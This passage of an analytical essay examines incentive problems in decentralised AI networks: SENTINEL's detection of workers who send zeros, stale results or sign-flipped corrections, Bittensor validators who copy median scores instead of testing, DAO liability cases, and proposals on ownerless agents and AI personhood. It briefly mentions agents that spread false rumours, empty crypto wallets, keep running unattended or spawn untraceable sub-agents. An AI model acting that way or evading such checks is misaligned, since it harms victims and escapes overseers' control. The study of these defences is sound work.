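The verifier measures how far each worker's result is from this average and flags distances that would be unusual for an honest worker. It bans a worker immediately for an extreme deviation, or after five violations otherwise. One violation is cancelled after 100 clean steps. Bad results from an early stage can make honest workers in later stages look dishonest, so the verifier also signals later verifiers to disregard the affected batch.

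Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the extra computing as minimal. These are some of their results when a quarter of the workers in each stage were dishonest:

| What dishonest workers sent | Workers caught | Final prediction error | Error without SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing false (no attack) | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Zeros instead of results | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Results from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
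| Corrections from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Corrections with subtle noise | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Corrections with 10% of the signs reversed | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |

A worker that sends zeros or old results is free-riding because it skips the calculation, whereas a saboteur that reverses signs does the calculation and then spoils the result. In these tests, SENTINEL caught every free-rider but missed some saboteurs. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks it misses do little damage, but reversed signs raised the error by 0.16, four times the gap they describe as close to normal in a test of a larger model.

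SENTINEL caught 87–92% of dishonest workers in tests with a mixture of attacks, where three of the eight workers in each stage were dishonest. Between 8% and 18% of the workers it flagged were honest. In one test on a model twice the size, it caught every worker that sent old results, but five of every eight it flagged were honest. If contributors expected payment, mistakes like these would drive away careful workers.

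The method also needs trusted verifiers and an honest majority of workers in every stage. If the network randomly assigns 256 workers to 16 stages of 16, and no more than 19 are dishonest, Dolatabadi and colleagues' formula gives at least a 95% chance that every stage has an honest majority. The formula is cautious, so the true limit is probably higher than 19. However, one person could register 20 workers under different names unless somebody checks who owns them.

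Other networks pay people to check contributions. In *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), validators rerun part of a worker's training and compare the results, as in a random audit. Gauntlet instead measures how much a contribution improves the model. In simulations described in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), a contributor that trained on twice as much data received a higher rating, so the rating responds to effort.

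Gauntlet later filtered contributions to a 72-billion-parameter model. According to *Covenant-72B* (2026), an average of 24.4 contributors submitted work at each step, and Gauntlet used the work of 16.9. The unused work included poor-quality submissions and submissions that failed technical checks, as well as suspected copying, so the proportion left out is not a rate of cheating.

### Validators who copy one another

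IOTA and Covenant-72B both use Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays strangers for AI work and pays other strangers to check it. Bittensor consists of separate markets called subnets, each with its own task. A typical round works as follows:

1. *Miners* do the task, such as answering questions or training part of a model.
2. *Validators* test the miners' work and divide a total score of 1 among them.
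3. About every 72 minutes, the network calculates a median score for each miner. Validators with more of Bittensor's currency behind them, their *stake*, have more influence on the median.
4. The network creates new currency and pays the miners according to the medians. It pays validators according to their stake and how well their scores match the medians.

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) report that miners receive 41% of a subnet's rewards, validators 41% and the subnet's creator 18%. Validators are therefore paid to monitor, but their pay depends on agreeing with other validators, which they can do without testing anything.

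*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the organisation that developed the network, sets out the rule behind this problem:

counted score = the lower of the validator's score and the median

Suppose there are two miners, and the median validator score for each is 0.5. An honest validator that gave them 0.6 and 0.4 receives credit for 0.5 and 0.4, a total of 0.9. A validator that waits for the others' scores and submits the medians receives credit for the full 1.0. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* explains that many large copiers used this method to earn more per unit of stake than any honest validator.

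Validators that copy are free-riding on the monitoring done by others. If most validators copy, miners' pay depends on the few that still test them. Bad miners then keep their income for longer, and good new miners take longer to gain recognition.

Bittensor's remedy is *commit–reveal*, in which each validator submits encrypted scores that are decrypted automatically after a set period. A validator that copies others can see only their old scores, which will be wrong if the miners' performance has changed. Version 3.0 launched in December 2024, according to Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0*.

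How well concealing scores deters copying depends on how often miners' performance changes. Suppose testing costs a validator $4 per round, and a validator who copies old scores loses $10 whenever they are wrong. If the scores are wrong in half of all rounds, copying costs $5 per round on average, so testing is cheaper. But if they are wrong in a tenth of rounds, copying costs $1 and saves the validator $3. Bittensor acknowledges that concealment cannot stop copying on a subnet where the miners' ranking hardly changes.

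The working paper measured the effect by adding an artificial copier with 5% of the stake to historical data from 30 subnets and comparing its income per unit of stake with that of the median validator. People who do not want to test miners can instead delegate their currency to a validator, which keeps 18% of what they earn. Copying is therefore better than delegating as long as the copier's income stays above 82% of the median.

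| Copier's income with concealed scores | What it means | Subnets |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median at every delay tested | Copying pays better than typical honest work | 10 |
| Between 82% and 100% of the median | Copying pays less than honest work but more than delegating | 20 |
| 82% of the median or less | A copier would do better to delegate | 0 |

Hiding the scores for 72 minutes was enough to bring the copier below the median on five subnets, but two others needed a delay of almost 23 hours. Longer delays also make it harder for new miners to prove themselves before the network removes them.

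Even on the five subnets where concealment worked best, the copier earned about 95% of the median. That comparison leaves out the cost of testing, so copying remains more profitable if honest work costs a validator more than 5% of its income. The simulation also had only one copier, so it does not show what would happen if many validators copied at once.

There is little good evidence on the newer versions. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* quotes a staking company's claim that the difference in returns between copiers and other validators is "now negligible", but gives no data. If the claim is true, copiers still earn about as much as validators who do the work.

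The working paper suggests two further remedies. A subnet could occasionally include work whose quality it already knows and penalise validators that score it wrongly, which is the same principle as a deposit with random audits. The alternative, *peer prediction*, compares the reports of two validators:

payment = agreement on the same miner − agreement on different miners

The two validators earn money only if their reports match more often on the same miner than on different miners. If both give every miner the same report, such as "good", they earn nothing because they agree equally often in both comparisons. However, validators that secretly share detailed scores could still produce matching reports.

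A few large holders could also control the medians. Lui and Sun found that the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake in the median subnet. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake. Large holders have more reason to monitor a subnet because they lose more if it fails, but they can also favour miners they own. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, and their data ends in February 2025, just before Bittensor changed how it values subnets.

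One study found that validators' rewards followed stake more closely than agreement with the consensus, and proposed paying more for agreement. Unless scores are well concealed, that would help validators who copy others' scores, since copying the median produces almost perfect agreement.

### Members who answer for an organisation

A court may be able to hold members of a network responsible even if no company runs it. US courts have considered this question for *decentralised autonomous organisations* (DAOs), in which holders of a digital token vote on decisions and software on a blockchain carries out many of those decisions.

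In 2021 the company bZeroX handed control of its trading platform to a DAO. The founders told members that this would protect the platform from regulators. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator, settled with the company and its two founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO, by then named Ooki DAO, for illegal trading. A federal court in California treated the DAO as an unincorporated association that could be sued, and let the regulator deliver the court papers through the DAO's help chat and online forum.

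Nobody defended the DAO in the case, and in June 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. The judgment was against the organisation rather than named members, and there appears to be no public record that anyone paid. The regulator had more success against the founders, who could be identified and located.

Customers of the same platform brought a separate case after a hacker tricked a developer and stole about $55 million. In 2023 another federal judge let them argue that the DAO was a *general partnership*, a business whose partners are personally liable for its debts. In November 2024 a third judge ruled similarly on Lido DAO, which runs a service for earning returns on cryptocurrency. The judge let an investor who had lost money on its tokens proceed against the DAO and three investment firms that had allegedly helped to run it, but dismissed the claim against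 a fourth firm because the investor had not alleged enough involvement. Both rulings were about whether the claims could proceed, so neither awarded any money.

Partnership liability can give someone a reason to monitor when no one had one before. Suppose a DAO with 1,000 equal members ran the purchasing agents. If the members split a $1,000 loss, each would pay $1, and a $4 monitoring check would save each member one cent. If the customer could collect the whole loss from one rich, identifiable member that could not recover anything from the others, the check would save that member $10. That member would then pay for the check, provided it had enough influence to ensure the check was done.

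If liability depends on taking part in a DAO's governance, members can avoid it by not taking part. In the Ooki case, the regulator counted token holders as members if they had voted. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, warning that this would discourage good governance. A holder could become liable by voting for better security, but not by ignoring every vote. Basing liability on members' power to control the DAO, whether or not they use it, would remove this incentive to abstain, but it might make small holders liable even if they could not have changed anything.

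Members can also register their DAO as a company with limited liability, as Wyoming has allowed since 2021. Victims then know whom to sue, but can collect only what the organisation owns.

### Agents without a traceable owner

A DAO has members even if they are hard to find, but an agent may have no known owner at all. Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, has developed a way of classifying agents with his colleagues Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph. It compares AI agents to dogs and their wild relatives, because the law has long distinguished between animals with owners and those without. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock gives an example of each class:

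| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | *Pomeranian*: Air Canada's chatbot, which promised a discount | *Fox*: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| More dangerous | *Pit bull*: a military AI system | *Wolf*: an agent that can empty someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Harvard Magazine compares AI systems to animals. Owners are responsible for both low-risk systems (Pomeranians) and riskier ones (pit bulls), though the riskier ones need stricter rules. Ownerless systems that pose little danger (foxes) are largely tolerated, although a model's creator could still be liable for sharing a malicious one on purpose or being extremely careless. For dangerous ownerless systems (wolves), the main aim is to keep them away from anything they could damage.

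Weinstock proposes a digital "collar" that identifies an agent's owner and permissions. A bank could refuse all agents without a collar, while a shop might let them browse but not buy. Nobody would have to find a missing owner after a loss. An agent's access matters more here than its design, because the same agent becomes more dangerous when somebody gives it a bank account.

The classification has a weakness because it treats having a responsible owner and being under control as the same thing. Harvard Magazine presents the attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario. But OpenAI owned all the agents involved, so they were pit bulls whose owner had lost control. Calling them wolves could excuse a company that anyone can identify and sue.

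The number of truly ownerless agents is also uncertain. Weinstock expects that agents will create other agents through so many layers that nobody can connect the last one to a person. He also describes agents that finish their task and keep running because nobody has switched them off. In both cases, somebody started the process and somebody probably pays for the computers, so an owner may exist even if nobody can trace them. Better records would reduce such cases, but they would not help with an agent that earns its own money and keeps running after its owner dies.

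### An agent with its own money

Weinstock suggests treating an agent that nobody can trace to a person somewhat like a corporation, so that a victim could sue it. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) similarly view legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up. An agent could be allowed to make contracts and required to pay damages without being given a vote, and without anyone claiming that it is conscious.

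Leibo and colleagues draw on maritime law. A ship can cause great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a series of companies, so a court can seize the ship itself and sell it if the owner does not come forward to pay the claim. They propose that a court could similarly seize an agent's operating funds or order the "arrest" of its software. An agent that pays for its own servers would have to stop once its money was gone, even if the threat of losing that money had never influenced its behaviour.

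However, a ship is one large object that has to enter a port, whereas an agent can run as several copies in different countries and move its money within seconds. A court could reliably seize the funds only if a bank or another outside party already held them.

Mukherjee and Chang describe how Roman law treated slaves as property but let them trade with a fund called a *peculium*. The master was liable for their business debts up to the value of the fund, or in full if he had ordered the transaction. Under a similar rule, B would owe no more than the fund it had given its agent, unless it had told the agent to make the purchase that failed.

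The strongest objection to legal personhood is that people would use it to escape their own losses. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, For, and by the People* (2017) that artificial persons could become shields against liability. Suppose B runs its check because it is liable for the full $1,000. B then transfers the work to an agent that is a legal person, leaves it $50 and collects the profits as they come in. The agent can lose only $50, so nobody has a reason to run B's check. If A and C still check, the customer bears an expected loss of $9.50 per order.

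Companies can already do something similar with a poorly funded subsidiary. Personhood for agents would make this much easier, because an agent could create new agents in seconds, each with its own empty account.

Supporters can reply that the agent's liability should add to its owner's, not replace it. Under maritime law, for example, a claimant can often sue a ship's owner as well as the ship. Leibo and colleagues also think personhood is mainly useful for accountability when an agent's owner is missing. B would then gain nothing by transferring its work to an agent that others could trace back to B.

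That reply works only if owners are easy to trace. If personhood applied only to ownerless agents, B would have a reason to become untraceable. B could abandon the agent on paper and collect the profits through an anonymous account. The law would therefore also have to require an agent to keep enough money where neither the agent nor a hidden owner could withdraw it. The customer could claim up to that amount, whoever was behind the agent.

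But a customer or payment company could demand this money as a deposit without making the agent a legal person. Personhood would add a defendant that a court could name, which would help if the two sides disagreed about who should receive the deposit. It would not make an underfunded agent more careful or leave its victims better off.

Mukherjee and Chang reject AI personhood and would trace responsibility to people. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI personhood. Tracing is the better approach to B's shell, because B chose to leave it underfunded and kept the profits. But tracing cannot help the victim of an agent whose creator is dead or unknown.

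For those victims, Weinstock suggests insurance pools funded by the industry or compensation funds run by governments. A fund could repay the customer's $1,000 even if nobody identified the agent. But sharing the cost would again weaken each contributor's reason to prevent losses, so the fund would need a rule that led to fewer claims. For example, it could charge payment companies more if they served agents without a verified owner.
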